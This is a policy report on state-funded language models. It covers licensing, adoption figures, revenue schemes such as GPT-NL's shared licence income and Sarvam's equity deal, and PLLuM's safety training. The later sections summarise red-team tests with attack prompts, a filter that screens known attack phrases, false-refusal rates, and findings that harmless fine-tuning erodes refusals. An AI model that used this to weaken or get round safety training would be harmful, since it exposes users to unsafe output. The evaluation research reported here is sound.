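A cleaner test would use a model whose licence changed while its weights stayed the same, such as Microsoft's Phi-2. A researcher could count the adapted versions made before and after the licence change and compare the difference with the trend for similar models.

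Some users also ignore licences. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found many cases in which people adapted a model with restrictive terms and published the result under a more permissive licence. This happened with Gemma, although its terms must be passed on with every derivative. If hobbyists ignore a restriction but banks and municipalities obey it, the restriction mostly affects the users a public project most wants to attract.

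#### Which models people download

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models. By March 2026, the Chinese models among them had been downloaded 1.15 billion times, the American ones 723 million times and the European ones 163 million times. Europe's share of newly published adaptations fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026, while the share of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, reached 69%.

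These figures show what a national model competes with. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) likewise found that a handful of models dominate and the vast majority see little use. The figures do not measure how Europe's national models are doing, because the European category contains only the French company Mistral and Hugging Face's small SmolLM models, and excludes Apertus and PLLuM.

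A model's size also affects who can use it. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted. K-EXAONE 2.0 has a generous licence, but at 750 billion parameters it is too large for most local firms to use unless somebody hosts it. A project that wants many users probably needs to publish a small version too.

Download counts can overstate or understate how much a model is used. Automated software tests repeatedly download small models without using them for anything. A bank that copies a model once and serves 10,000 employees with it counts as one download.

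Access to training data also seems to matter less to people than a funder might hope. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of 851,000 models, found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Publishing the data may be worthwhile for auditors and researchers, but it is unlikely to attract many companies.

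#### Cheaper models that people didn't choose

Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many models through one account. From May to September 2025, closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and more than 95% of the spending, although they cost about six times as much as open models. Open models usually matched the closed ones on benchmarks within a few months.

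The researchers then calculated that average prices would fall by more than 70% if users replaced each closed model that was both worse and more expensive than some open model. Across the whole market, the savings would have been $24.8 billion in 2025. That total is a rough guide, because OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market. The calculation also leaves out anything that prices and benchmarks don't capture, such as reliability and the work of switching.

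Small users may have little to gain from open models. Eastwood's summary of the MIT study, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, gives average prices of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. At those prices, a town whose chatbot has 1,000 conversations a day of 2,000 tokens each would pay about $1,360 a year for a closed model and $170 for an open one. The saving of roughly $1,200 would cover only a few days of a programmer's time.

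The 80% figure is now out of date. According to *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, a 2026 post on an investor's blog, open-weight models had grown to 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be classed as open or closed. Developers evidently will switch to an open model when it is good enough. But Chinese models had 72.7% of the open-model tokens there in January 2026, by Lambert and Brand's count of the ten most used models each month, so most developers who switched did not choose European models.

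### A local chatbot against a commercial one

A public body may want its own copy of a model for reasons other than price. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) at the University of Lisbon tested whether such a copy could do the job of a commercial service. The Portuguese government's website, gov.pt, has a chatbot, supplied by a large technology company, that helps people find their way around more than 2,300 public services. The researchers worked with the agency responsible for that chatbot to build a rival that runs entirely on local machines.

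Both systems use retrieval, in which software searches the government's pages for text relevant to the question and gives it to the model along with the question. The researchers wrote 146 questions with correct answers and made a longer, chattier version of each question. Another AI model, Llama 3.3 70B, rated from 0 to 5 how closely each system's answer matched the correct one. A separate set of 61 questions tested whether the systems declined unsuitable requests, such as a diagnosis of depression.

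| System | Short questions | Longer questions | Unsuitable requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 | 98% |
| gov.pt commercial chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 | 100% |
| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 3.29 | 3.45 | 92% |
| Gervásio 8B with retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 2.54 | 2.35 | 84% |

The Lisbon group made Gervásio by training Llama further on Portuguese. The larger version, Gervásio 70B, performed about as well as the commercial chatbot. Its lead on short questions is too small to mean much, particularly because the judge was the model it was built from and may have scored answers in a familiar style higher. The local system also wrongly rejected 6% of the legitimate questions.

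Branco and colleagues describe their approach as using small models, but the winning model has 70 billion parameters, as many as the larger Apertus. The 8-billion-parameter version performed far worse, even with retrieval. The main result therefore offers little reassurance to a municipality hoping to run a chatbot on one cheap machine.

The researchers made the large model easier to run through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. At the usual 16 bits per weight, 70 billion parameters take up about 140 gigabytes. At 4 bits they take about 35, and the system fitted into roughly 48 gigabytes of GPU memory. Serving many people at once takes more memory. With ten Nvidia L40 GPUs and 100 simultaneous users, 95% of users got a passage of 100 tokens, perhaps 75 words, within 30 seconds. With 500 users, 95% got it within 89 seconds. The researchers consider this affordable for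 a national agency, but they don't compare its cost with the price of the commercial service.

Retrieval helped the larger model more than the extra Portuguese training did. On short questions, further training raised Llama's score from 3.29 to 3.53, and retrieval raised it again to 4.14. A government that spends its whole budget on training may miss the larger improvement from search software.

The researchers needed to download and adapt the model's weights, but they did not need its training data. A permissive or use-restricted licence would allow such a system, and a non-commercial licence might too if the agency ran the system itself.

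### Why a free model can go unused

Besides a licence, a company usually needs an open model to be in a format its software can read, and either a machine large enough to run it or a provider that hosts it. It also needs a reason to prefer the open model to the one it already uses.

In March 2026, the Indian start-up Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, designed to handle 22 Indian languages and trained on computers provided by the government's IndiaAI Mission. According to Open Source For You's *Sarvam AI Launches Open Source Models But Developer Adoption Faces Friction*, developers found no files in GGUF, the format used by llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. The models also had limited support in vLLM, which companies use to serve many people at once. Such early gaps often close within weeks, but they may still lose users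 because many developers try a new model only once.

A new architecture makes this problem more likely, because developers have to add support for it to each program that runs the model. GPT-NL should have less trouble because it follows the Llama design, which common programs already support. A ministry that copies South Korea's "from scratch" rule should also pay for adding support for the model to llama.cpp and vLLM.

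Volunteers and companies can do some of this work. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, an account that repackages other people's models for home computers, had 16.4% of downloads of models less than a year old between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer. These intermediaries can help only if the licence lets them share modified copies. Limits on distribution like those on the first K-EXAONE would discourage most of them.

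Publicly funded models can get few downloads. In June 2026, Kocoń and colleagues' Hugging Face page for the 12-billion-parameter base model from PLLuM's second generation showed 110 downloads in the previous month. Three quantised versions existed, but no commercial provider on Hugging Face hosted the model, so a company that wanted to try it had to run it itself.

This is only one model in the family, and people who want a chatbot would choose the chat version. But developers would use a base model to build something new, so 110 downloads is a poor sign. Downloads don't measure public benefit, though. The Polish government plans to put a PLLuM assistant in its mObywatel app, and if that succeeds, millions of people could use the model without anyone downloading it again.

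Bielik, a Polish rival to PLLuM, took a simpler approach to licensing and allowed free commercial use from the beginning. Volunteers at the SpeakLeash Foundation developed it with computing time from the academic centre Cyfronet. Ulatowska (2025), in *Polish Language Models in Business and Public Sector*, lists the Chancellery of the Prime Minister and the EU Council as adopters of Bielik, and the software company Comarch as an adopter of PLLuM. The licence may not explain Bielik's adoption, because Bielik also came out a year earlier and some PLLuM models allow commercial use too.

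Ulatowska's interviews with seven people from the two projects suggest why organisations might want either model. The developers stressed that companies with medical, financial or legal records could keep them on their own machines. One said that running Bielik locally cuts costs to the price of electricity, but this leaves out the cost of the machine and the people who maintain it. In a survey by SpeakLeash experts, which Ulatowska cites, about half of Polish companies used language models, and ChatGPT was by far the most common. Those companies would have to replace a tool that already works to adopt a national model.

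A project can find out what is stopping people from using its model. If it has a non-commercial licence, it can track how many requests for commercial permission it receives, how long it takes to answer them and how many applicants give up. If the licence already allows commercial use and few people use the model, the licence is unlikely to be the problem. Before launch, the project could pay a small firm that had no part in the work to install the model from the public download page and record every point where it gets stuck.

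## Deciding what the public gets back

A government that gives a model away can still use it in its own offices, and it collects more tax from local firms that earn more because of the model. Some funders want a more direct return, usually to pay for the next version or because they don't want companies to profit from public work without paying.

| Return | How it works | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
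| Paid licence | Commercial users pay a fee for the weights or for hosted access | Permissive licences on the same weights |
| Royalty | Users pay a percentage of what they earn with the model | Permissive licences |
| Share for data owners | The developer passes on part of its income | Nothing by itself, but the income usually comes from a paid licence or royalty |
| Equity | The state owns part of the developer | Nothing, though free weights may lower the value of the shares |
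| Reciprocal sharing | Anyone who distributes an improved version must publish it on the same terms | Permissive licences, and hosted-only release, which gives outsiders nothing to improve |
| Levy | A law makes companies pay part of their revenue from AI models into a fund | Nothing |

A developer can't charge for weights it also releases under Apache 2.0, because anyone who downloads them can give copies to others. It can sell support or a hosted service, but so can other companies.

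### Falcon's short-lived royalty

The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body funded by the Abu Dhabi government, released its Falcon 40B model in May 2023 with a royalty clause. Companies owed nothing on the first $1 million a year they earned from the model and 10% on anything above that. A firm that earned $3 million would have owed $200,000.

Within weeks the institute dropped the royalty and relicensed the model under Apache 2.0. Hardly anyone could have earned $1 million from Falcon by then, so the episode is no evidence of how much a royalty can raise.

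Royalties are also hard to calculate. If an accounting program has ten features and one of them uses Falcon, someone has to decide how much of the subscription price is due to Falcon. Falcon's developer must either trust the company's answer or pay for an audit. A fixed fee avoids this problem, but a start-up has to pay the fee before it has any customers.

### Making users share their improvements

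With reciprocal sharing, the public gets better models instead of money. Most share-alike licences don't affect a company that only hosts a model, but the European Union Public Licence (EUPL) does, because it treats online access to a program's essential functions as a form of distribution. Dutch public bodies often use the EUPL for their software, according to *Een licentie kiezen*, developer.overheid.nl's guide for government developers.

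The licence was designed for software and requires people to share the source code, which has no exact equivalent in an AI model. A project that wants improvements back should specify whether users must publish their adapted weights, their fine-tuning data or both.

A broad duty to share could also drive away careful users. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a national model on its customers' letters and uses it for a chatbot on its website. If the chatbot counts as distribution, the bank would have to publish weights that might reproduce parts of those letters, so it would probably choose another model. An exception for models adapted with confidential data would solve this, but companies could use it to keep other improvements private.

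### GPT-NL's paid licence

The Dutch project GPT-NL plans to charge for its model. TNO called the model "open" in the title of its launch announcement, *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023). It now publishes the source code and detailed information about the dataset, but offers the weights only under a controlled licence.

TNO's project page, *GPT‑NL*, gives a non-financial reason against a permissive licence. TNO wants to tell everyone who has the model about changes, for instance after a data owner withdraws, and under a permissive licence it would not know who had copies.

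The funder's rules also favour charging a fee. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reports that the €13.5 million subsidy requires GPT-NL to recover its running costs. A funder that sets this condition has largely ruled out a permissive licence, even if the agreement never mentions one.

The GPT-NL project promises data owners half of its revenue from commercial licences, according to slides published as Marketing OGZ's *GPT-NL* (2025). The other half pays for continuing GPT-NL, and nobody takes a profit. Data owners can take their share as access to the model instead of cash. The project chose this arrangement because it could not afford the millions it expected to pay to license the text in advance.

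#### The sums

The project wrote "revenue" without specifying whether it deducts costs first. Suppose it sells €1 million of licences and spends €400,000 on selling and supporting them. If it shares half of the full amount, data owners get €500,000 and the project keeps €100,000 after costs. If it shares half of what is left after costs, each side gets €300,000. The agreement with data owners has to specify which amount the project shares.

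The data owners and the project each get half of net revenue, meaning revenue after costs. The project's half would equal the original grant only after net revenue reached €27 million. At an invented price of €50,000 a year, and ignoring costs, that would take 54 customers ten years.

Nobody requires GPT-NL to earn back the grant, so a more useful test is whether it can earn enough to keep its team. TNO puts the team at about 25 people. If each cost €100,000 a year, also an invented figure, the project would need €2.5 million a year for salaries and therefore €5 million of net revenue. That would take 100 customers paying €50,000 each, and it would not cover computing time for a new model.

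GPT-NL's data owners carry much of the risk because their payment depends on its revenue. Norway's National Library pays 45 million kroner (roughly €4 million) a year for newspaper text, whether or not anybody uses its models. GPT-NL would need about €8 million a year in net revenue to pay its data owners as much.

#### Price and launch

The project had not published a price by late 2026. In February, TNO expected to give researchers access and start selling a professional licence in the second half of the year, with a hosted version to follow. KB (2026), the Dutch national library, which is testing the model, later expected the public version at the end of the year. TNO's project page, where the latest news was dated 10 November, listed neither a price nor a launch date.

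Before then, organisations can test the beta version for three to six months, paying for staff hours, a licence and an optional community fee. TNO installs the model on the customer's machines.

Nearly all of the early money came from the public sector. The interior ministry financed three of the first five trials, and the other two were for TNO and the Netherlands Forensic Institute, both partners in the project. When the KB joined, it listed only the ministry, TNO and the forensic institute as fellow launch partners, although the project had aimed for ten. The news publisher DPG Media had begun testing the model in its newsroom by November.

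In June, *Motie van de leden El Boujdaini en Kathmann* (2026), a motion by two members of parliament, proposed that the government become a launching customer for GPT-NL. This could give the project a steady income, but it would not prove that the model can earn money. When a ministry buys a licence, public money goes to the project, which passes half of it to data owners. Publishers may deserve that support, but the government could also pay them directly.

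### Keller's criticism and the project's answer

Paul Keller of Open Future, who criticised GPT-NL's data policy, also doubts that the model's contributors will be paid much. Publishers received no money upfront, so their return depends entirely on sales. Keller argues that if the model can't compete, their 50% share amounts to "50% of next to nothing". The Dutch authors' union also complains that it is unclear whether the journalists who wrote the archived articles will get any of the publishers' share.

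The project's team replies that it isn't trying to compete with the largest models. Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026), an article based on conversations with the team, describes the target customers as organisations that want control over their data and systems. A police laboratory or tax office might pay for a weaker model if it can run the model on its own machines.

The disagreement is mostly about how many such customers exist. TNO's policy suggests a fairly small market. Its staff use Microsoft's Copilot by default, and TNO is testing GPT-NL for cases where they can't, such as work with classified documents. Those customers have other choices, such as Apertus, which also runs on a customer's own machines, costs nothing to license and did better in Keller's comparison.

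Lensink, GPT-NL's product manager, seems to accept that the model matters only if people use it. *GPT-NL opens up* (2026), IO+'s report on one of Lensink's talks, argues that a sovereign model nobody uses is irrelevant. Lensink also says the model still needs work on simplifying text, one of the three jobs the project designed it for.

Rien van Beemen, who chairs the publishers' association, gives a different reason for taking part. Van Beemen hopes the deal will set a precedent and strengthen journalism's position over time. If another AI developer later pays for Dutch news because GPT-NL did, publishers could gain even if GPT-NL earns little. There is no evidence yet that this has happened.

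#### A levy on all commercial models

Keller would replace the revenue share with a levy on the revenue from every commercial use of models trained on publicly available information. Developers could train on that information without permission, and copyright owners would lose their current right to opt out under Article 4 of the EU copyright directive. In return, owners would get a right to payment that they couldn't sign away.

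Keller points out that GPT-NL's arrangement already works much like a levy. Money from users goes into a common fund, which pays data owners according to a formula based on use. Unlike a levy, the fund collects only from GPT-NL's customers. Large AI companies would never join voluntarily, so only a law could make them pay.

The size of the revenue base matters more than the rate. GPT-NL has to earn €1 million to give data owners €500,000, while a 1% levy would raise the same amount from €50 million of revenue across the whole market. The 1% is an example, since Keller proposes no rate in the article.

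A levy could also pay people who have nothing to sell to GPT-NL. News publishers have an association that can negotiate for them, but a blogger or Wikipedia volunteer doesn't. Keller would give part of the money to public-interest media, libraries and archives, open content projects and public AI infrastructure. A national model could then have a permissive licence and still receive money for its next version.

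Rights holders have opposed levies so far, and their objection is serious. Under a levy, a newspaper could no longer keep its work out of AI models, and money may not make up for that. Keller would let owners keep control over uses after training, such as a chatbot fetching today's article to answer a question. Newspapers probably have the most to lose from these uses, but keeping control over them wouldn't satisfy an author who objects to training itself.

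Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as revenue from a model, the same problem Falcon's royalty had. They would also need to settle whether a start-up that builds on Apertus has to pay. Under Keller's description it would, since the developers trained Apertus on web text. A project lead can't introduce the levy, so it isn't an option for a model due for release next year.

### Sarvam and India's compute for equity

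India left open the option of taking shares in the companies it funds. In January 2025, its government invited proposals for models under the IndiaAI Mission, a programme worth about ₹10,000 crore (100 billion rupees). It offered grants or free computing time first, and might later put in more money in exchange for equity on terms agreed by both sides, according to Outlook Business' *Govt May Take Equity Stake In AI model Makers*.

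Abhishek Singh, the ministry official in charge, expected developers to make money from the models but said the government would keep "full autonomy" to use them for the public good, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*.

The mission chose the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam in April 2025 and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 GPUs for six months. A public argument over the release terms followed. Paras Chopra, the founder of the software company Wingify, asked why privately funded start-ups published their models while Sarvam's taxpayer-subsidised model stayed closed.

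Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar answered that the state was getting equity in exchange for the computing time, and that Sarvam had promised to build services in the public interest and make the models cheaper to run in India. His argument has some merit, since the government gets something for its money. But any profit on the shares goes to the treasury, while the developers Chopra had in mind wanted the weights.

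Another co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, then promised to release the models under permissive licences. Outlook Business's *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs* presents this as a response to the pressure. The government may have expected it anyway, because its press office had called Sarvam's planned model "open source" in May 2025 (PIB, 2025). If open-source release was a condition of the award, nobody seems to have told the public clearly.

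Sarvam released its models under the Apache 2.0 license in March 2026, giving everyone the same right to use them that Singh had reserved for the government. That reservation still matters for state-backed models that developers don't publish.

#### Did the state pay 40% or 100%?

Telecomlive's *Sarvam AI will open source its IndiaAI Mission AI models* cites the IndiaAI website for the cost, ₹246.71 crore. A subsidy covered ₹98.68 crore, or 40%.

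Inc42's *Govt To Offer 100% Compute Subsidy To Sarvam, Others For Foundational Models* relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that the government would cover the full computing costs of foundation model developers. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* makes the same claim but lists Sarvam's subsidy as ₹98.68 crore out of ₹246.71 crore, which contradicts its headline.

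The prices are also consistent with a 40% subsidy. The full bill works out to about ₹137 per GPU hour, or about ₹82 after a 40% subsidy. The ministry had announced a price below ₹100 after a subsidy of that size.

In February 2026, PIB gave a lower official figure, describing support for start-ups of up to 25% of their computing costs through a mix of grants and equity. The terms may have changed, or the two offices may count the equity part differently. For Sarvam's 2025 award, 40% is the best-supported figure, and the official sources don't support 100%. An auditor should still ask for the sanction letter, the document that formally approves the money. Abhishek Upperwal, who runs Soket AI Labs, another start-up chosen for the mission, told Inc42 in 2025 that Soket hadn't yet received a proper sanction letter for the cash part of its request.

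#### What the shares might be worth

Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* reported that the Indian government was preparing to take a stake in Sarvam through convertible instruments, which are investments that turn into shares later, often at a discount. Sarvam was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, so a 1 to 2% stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million.

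At about ₹88 to the dollar, the 40% subsidy came to roughly $11 million and the full bill to $28 million. At the new valuation, $11 million would buy 0.7% of Sarvam and $28 million 1.9%. The reported stake could therefore mean that the state's support was larger than the recorded subsidy or that the state got its shares at a discount, but the available figures aren't enough to tell which.

On paper the stake is worth more than the subsidy, but the state can't spend shares in a private company. Sarvam may also be an exception among the start-ups in the programme. It raised $234 million, while most of the others attracted only a fraction of that, according to Telecomlive's *AI mission startups face funding gap*. A government that takes shares in all of them depends on one or two doing very well.

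The size of the state's stake also depends on when the price is set. If a start-up is worth $300 million when it gets the computing time, $11 million buys almost 4% of it. If the price isn't set until the company is worth $1.5 billion, the state gets less than 1%, even though its GPUs may have helped to raise the value. A funder that wants equity should agree on the price, or a cap on it, before it provides the computing time.

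India's largest award was a grant of ₹988 crore, ten times Sarvam's subsidy, to BharatGen, a consortium led by the public university IIT Bombay, to develop open-source models, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build* reports. This division seems sensible because equity suits a company that investors want to buy, while a grant suits a university project whose main product is a free model.

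### When revenue and reach conflict

Once a model exists, another copy of the weights costs almost nothing, so a fee keeps out people the project could have served for free. Suppose 20 large organisations would each gain €80,000 a year from a model and 80 small ones would each gain €10,000. At a price of €50,000, the large ones pay and the project earns €1 million. The small ones don't get the model, and the €800,000 a year they would have gained is lost.

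Charging a fee may still be justified if the project would otherwise close. A funder needs to compare the fee with the next grant. In this example, free release would produce €800,000 more benefit a year, but the government would have to replace the income from the fee. If it does not intend to pay for a second version, a modest fee may be better than a free model that nobody maintains.

The conflict is weakest when the likely customers are a few ministries and banks that want help with installation, and strongest when a model serves a language with few alternatives or the funder hopes hundreds of start-ups will build on it. Those start-ups don't yet know whether their products will sell, and many will use a free foreign model instead.

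A controlled licence lets a project charge different users different prices. In the example, it could give the model to the 80 small organisations for free and still collect €1 million from the large ones. GPT-NL could do this because it will know who its licensees are. Charging different prices adds paperwork and leads to arguments over who counts as small.

The clearest sign that a fee is failing is that, a year or two after launch, most of the income still comes from bodies that the same government funds. Such a project is living on a grant that goes through more hands. A project lead can also look for these earlier signs:

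- Organisations finish a paid trial but don't buy a licence.
- Many people ask for the price and few reply after hearing it.
- The staff who negotiate, invoice and check licences cost more than the licences bring in.
- Data owners decline to supply text for the next version, because their first payments were too small to bother with.

A project that sees these signs may find it hard to change course. For example, if TNO released GPT-NL's weights under a permissive licence, the revenue it has promised to share with publishers would almost disappear, so TNO would probably need the publishers' agreement first.

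A funder can prepare for this by putting a buyout price in the data agreement. For example, the agreement could let the state end the revenue share three years after launch by paying the data owners €1.5 million. That is what they would earn in three years if net revenue were €1 million a year, and it is about a ninth of GPT-NL's original grant. Some publishers may refuse at any price because they care more about who can get the weights than about money, and the funder should find that out before training begins.

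## Deciding who may adapt the model and who answers for its safety

Whether a model is free or paid for, someone has to train it to handle harmful and sensitive requests. The release terms affect who can do this training, use the results and undo them. Poland's PLLuM project is a useful case because its developers tested their models at each stage of safety training and published the figures.

### How safety fine-tuning works

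After pretraining, a language model mainly continues text, so it may answer if someone asks how to make a bomb. Developers therefore train it on requests paired with good replies. PLLuM's developers used 57,940 of these pairs. This training teaches it to follow instructions, but the model becomes cautious only if enough of the examples show caution.

Next, PLLuM's annotators ranked four answers to the same request from best to worst, producing up to six pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. If all four were bad, an annotator could write a better one. By October 2024 the team had 57,374 pairs, and about 10,000 of its examples dealt with controversial or sensitive subjects. Only specially trained staff at NASK, a state research institute, handled the toxic examples.

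The developers then train the model to favour the preferred answers. For the final models they used ORPO, which compares the odds the model gives to each answer, where odds are a probability *p* divided by 1 − *p*. Suppose the model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.5, averaged over the words. The odds are 0.25 and 1, so their ratio *r* is 0.25. ORPO adds a penalty proportional to log(1 + 1/*r*), here about 1.6, to the ordinary training error. If training swaps the two probabilities, *r* rises to 4 and the logarithm falls to about 0.2.

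The developers measure how often the model gives unsafe answers to harmful prompts (the attack success rate) and how often it refuses harmless ones (the false refusal rate). Kocoń and colleagues used 18,656 harmful prompts and 9,724 harmless ones. Another AI model wrote the prompts, using ten attack techniques and adding Polish slang, dialect and typing errors. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the answers to the harmful prompts.

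| Model | Harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo, Mistral's own instruction-tuned version | 21.85% | 0.62% |
| PLLuM-12B-nc after example answers | 77.61% | 0.62% |
| PLLuM-12B-nc after preference training | 1.03% | 3.31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's own instruction-tuned version | 19.66% | 0.86% |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B after example answers | 78.60% | 1.20% |
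| Llama-PLLuM-8B after preference training | 0.76% | 5.27% |

The PLLuM models trained only on example answers were far less safe than the models Mistral and Meta had tuned. PLLuM's developers had started from base versions without those companies' safety training, and their examples mostly taught the models to comply with requests. Preference training then cut the attack success rate to about 1%.

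The trade-off was more refusals. The larger PLLuM-8x7B-nc refused the most harmless prompts, at 8.69%. Those prompts covered the same 14 hazard categories as the harmful ones, so the model would probably refuse a town hall's ordinary questions about parking permits less often.

A developer can make a model fail on fewer harmful prompts by letting it refuse more harmless ones, or the reverse. *PLLuM-Align* (Seweryn, Kołos and colleagues, 2025) reports a 70-billion-parameter model that failed on 5.31% of harmful prompts and refused 2.23% of harmless ones. Kocoń and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter chat model failed on 0.79% of harmful prompts but refused 5.22% of harmless ones. A funding agreement should limit both rates, because a model that refused every prompt would never fail on a harmful one.

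All these figures come from the developers' own tests. People from the same consortium wrote attack prompts for the training data, so the models may do worse against attackers who try new methods. Using Llama Guard as the judge is another weakness, because the answers were in Polish. NASK's own researchers, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025), say in *PL-Guard* that most moderation tools are heavily biased towards English and other widely used languages.

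### Why Polish tests matter more than Polish training data

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.32% of the English prompts in a newly written test and 24.27% of the Polish ones. A ministry that tested it only in English would have concluded that it was almost always safe. Mistral Nemo, by contrast, failed more often in English (28.73%) than in Polish (23.15%).

A translated safety test can understate how often a model fails. On DoNotAnswer, a widely used safety test, Llama's failure rate was 0.74% in English and 3.51% in Polish. Kocoń and colleagues suggest that translation can weaken a harmful prompt, and that developers may have trained their models on well-known tests.

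The case for Polish training data is more mixed. The team compared English preference data, Polish data and a mixture of the two. Polish data gave the best results overall, but models trained on the English or mixed data were competitive on safety. Their weaknesses were unnatural Polish and answers that didn't suit Polish culture. Translation helped little, because only about 5% of the machine-translated examples passed human checking.

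*The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) reports that annotators often preferred answers from models trained mostly on English, so preference training brought back English habits, such as English punctuation in emails, that the example answers had already corrected. A small project could reasonably borrow English safety data to save money, but it should pay native speakers to write the tests and check the language.

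### The filter around the model

PLLuM's developers also built a filter called Guard, which stands between the user and the model and checks traffic both ways:

1. Guard replaces names, addresses and identity numbers with placeholders.
2. A keyword list catches slurs and known attack phrases.
3. Three small classifiers look for harmful, erotic and aggressive text.
4. If an answer fails, Guard asks the model to rewrite it, then checks the new version before the user sees it.

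The rewriting step works only if the user waits for the whole answer. If the words appear as the model produces them, Guard can stop the answer partway and show a refusal, but the user has already read the beginning.

The classifiers vary in quality. In tests, the harmful-content classifier caught about 94% of harmful texts. The aggression classifier caught 68% of aggressive texts, and only 64% of the texts it flagged were aggressive. On 1,600 prompts from an independent ethics board, the whole system was right 94% of the time, for both neutral and adversarial prompts.

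People who download PLLuM's weights don't get Guard, so a hosted service can be noticeably safer than the same model on a company's own server. A safety figure for the service is therefore weak evidence of how safe the weights are on their own.

### What PLLuM's developers released

A company that adapts PLLuM needs the data and tools as well as the weights. The project shared much less of those.

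| Item | What exists | What is public | Can a company use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12B chat model, first generation | Weights | Weights, Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| 12B-nc chat model, first generation | Weights | Weights, CC BY-NC 4.0 | No |
| Preference pairs | 94,396 | 4,307, CC BY-SA | Yes, on share-alike terms |
| Example answers | 57,940 used in training | Fewer than 1,000, after sharing contact details | Depends on the dataset's licence |
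| Safety test prompts | 18,656 harmful, 9,724 harmless | Samples of 428 and 484 | Depends on the dataset's licence |
| Guard filter | Working system | No public copy seems to exist | No |

The public preference pairs are a representative sample of the full dataset, which makes them of limited use for safety work. Seweryn and colleagues count 4,239 pairs in the full dataset that come from toxic prompts and deliberate attacks on the model, while the public sample has 133. The Polish Ministry of Digital Affairs, which publishes the models on Hugging Face, listed no datasets there in May 2026.

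A project has good reasons to withhold some of its safety materials. Attackers could learn from the harmful prompts, and other developers could train on the safety test, which would make its scores meaningless. But the project could keep the test private and run it on request for any firm that sends in an adapted model. It has less reason to withhold the preferred answers, since these are examples of how a model should behave.

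The published safety scores also tend to be for models with restrictive licences. For the 12B and 8x7B models, Kocoń and colleagues' results cover the non-commercial versions, not the Apache-licensed ones that a company would choose. Polskie Radio reported NASK's figure that attacks on the July 2025 model succeed in only two or three cases per 100, but according to CYFRAGOVPL's *PLLuM 12b nc base 2507*, only universities, heritage institutions and other research bodies may use the base version, and the project can reject an applicant.

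NASK offers a separate Polish safety classifier, *HerBERT-Guard for Polish*, that anyone can download, but its licence forbids commercial use. The base model and both public datasets behind it allow commercial use, so the restriction must come from NASK's own unpublished data or from its choice of licence. A ministry that wants companies to run safer Polish chatbots could ask NASK to change the licence.

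### What each form of release allows

A permissive licence lets anyone make the model safer or, by accident or on purpose, less safe, and then share or sell the result. Apache 2.0, for example, doesn't require anyone who distributes a modified model to warn users that it no longer refuses certain requests. A use-restricted licence allows the same work, except for the purposes it forbids.

PLLuM is a good example of outsiders improving a model's safety. Its developers did not help build Llama 3.1, but their 8-billion-parameter version of it gave far fewer unsafe answers in Polish than Meta's. They could adapt the model because Meta had published the weights under a licence that allowed it.

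No outside team seems to have published a similar before-and-after result for a state-funded model. The closest work in Poland is a filter from SpeakLeash, which develops the Bielik models. *Bielik Guard* describes two small classifiers trained on 6,885 Polish texts that community members labelled. An operator could put them in front of PLLuM or any other Polish model.

With a non-commercial licence, a university can do the same research and publish a safer model, but companies can't put that model in a product. The university can partly get around this restriction by publishing its safety data separately under an open licence. A company could then repeat the training on a permissively licensed version. This makes the 4,307 pairs useful despite their small number.

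In a hosted-only release, the operator does all the safety work. It can correct a fault for every user at once, and it sees what people ask. Outsiders can report problems but can't fix them, so a hospital that finds the model's answers about drug doses too cautious has to wait for the operator to change them.

A project can get some of that benefit and still publish weights. *Launch of the New PLLuM Language Models*, from the Institute of Slavic Studies PAS, reports that the developers studied real conversations from the hosted PLLuM Chat to make the next generation's answers safer. They released the 11 new models under open licences.

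### Harmless training can weaken safety

A company may make a model less safe without meaning to. In *Unforgotten Safety*, a study from December 2025, researchers further trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on school mathematics, film reviews or computer code. None of this material was harmful, yet attacks succeeded more often afterwards. Safety fell further when they added some harmful examples to the data. The study treats the effect as forgetting, in which new training overwrites part of what the model had learned.

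These are small, old models, and nobody seems to have run the same test on a national model. Other teams have found the effect with ordinary instruction data, however, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises their explanations:

- Safety training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer. If a company's examples all begin with "Certainly", the habit of opening with a refusal may fade.
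- The changes may sit in a small share of the weights, which later training can easily disturb.
- Pretraining involves far more data than safety training, so further training may pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour.
- Some fine-tuning examples do more damage than others because of their content or their similarity to the safety data.

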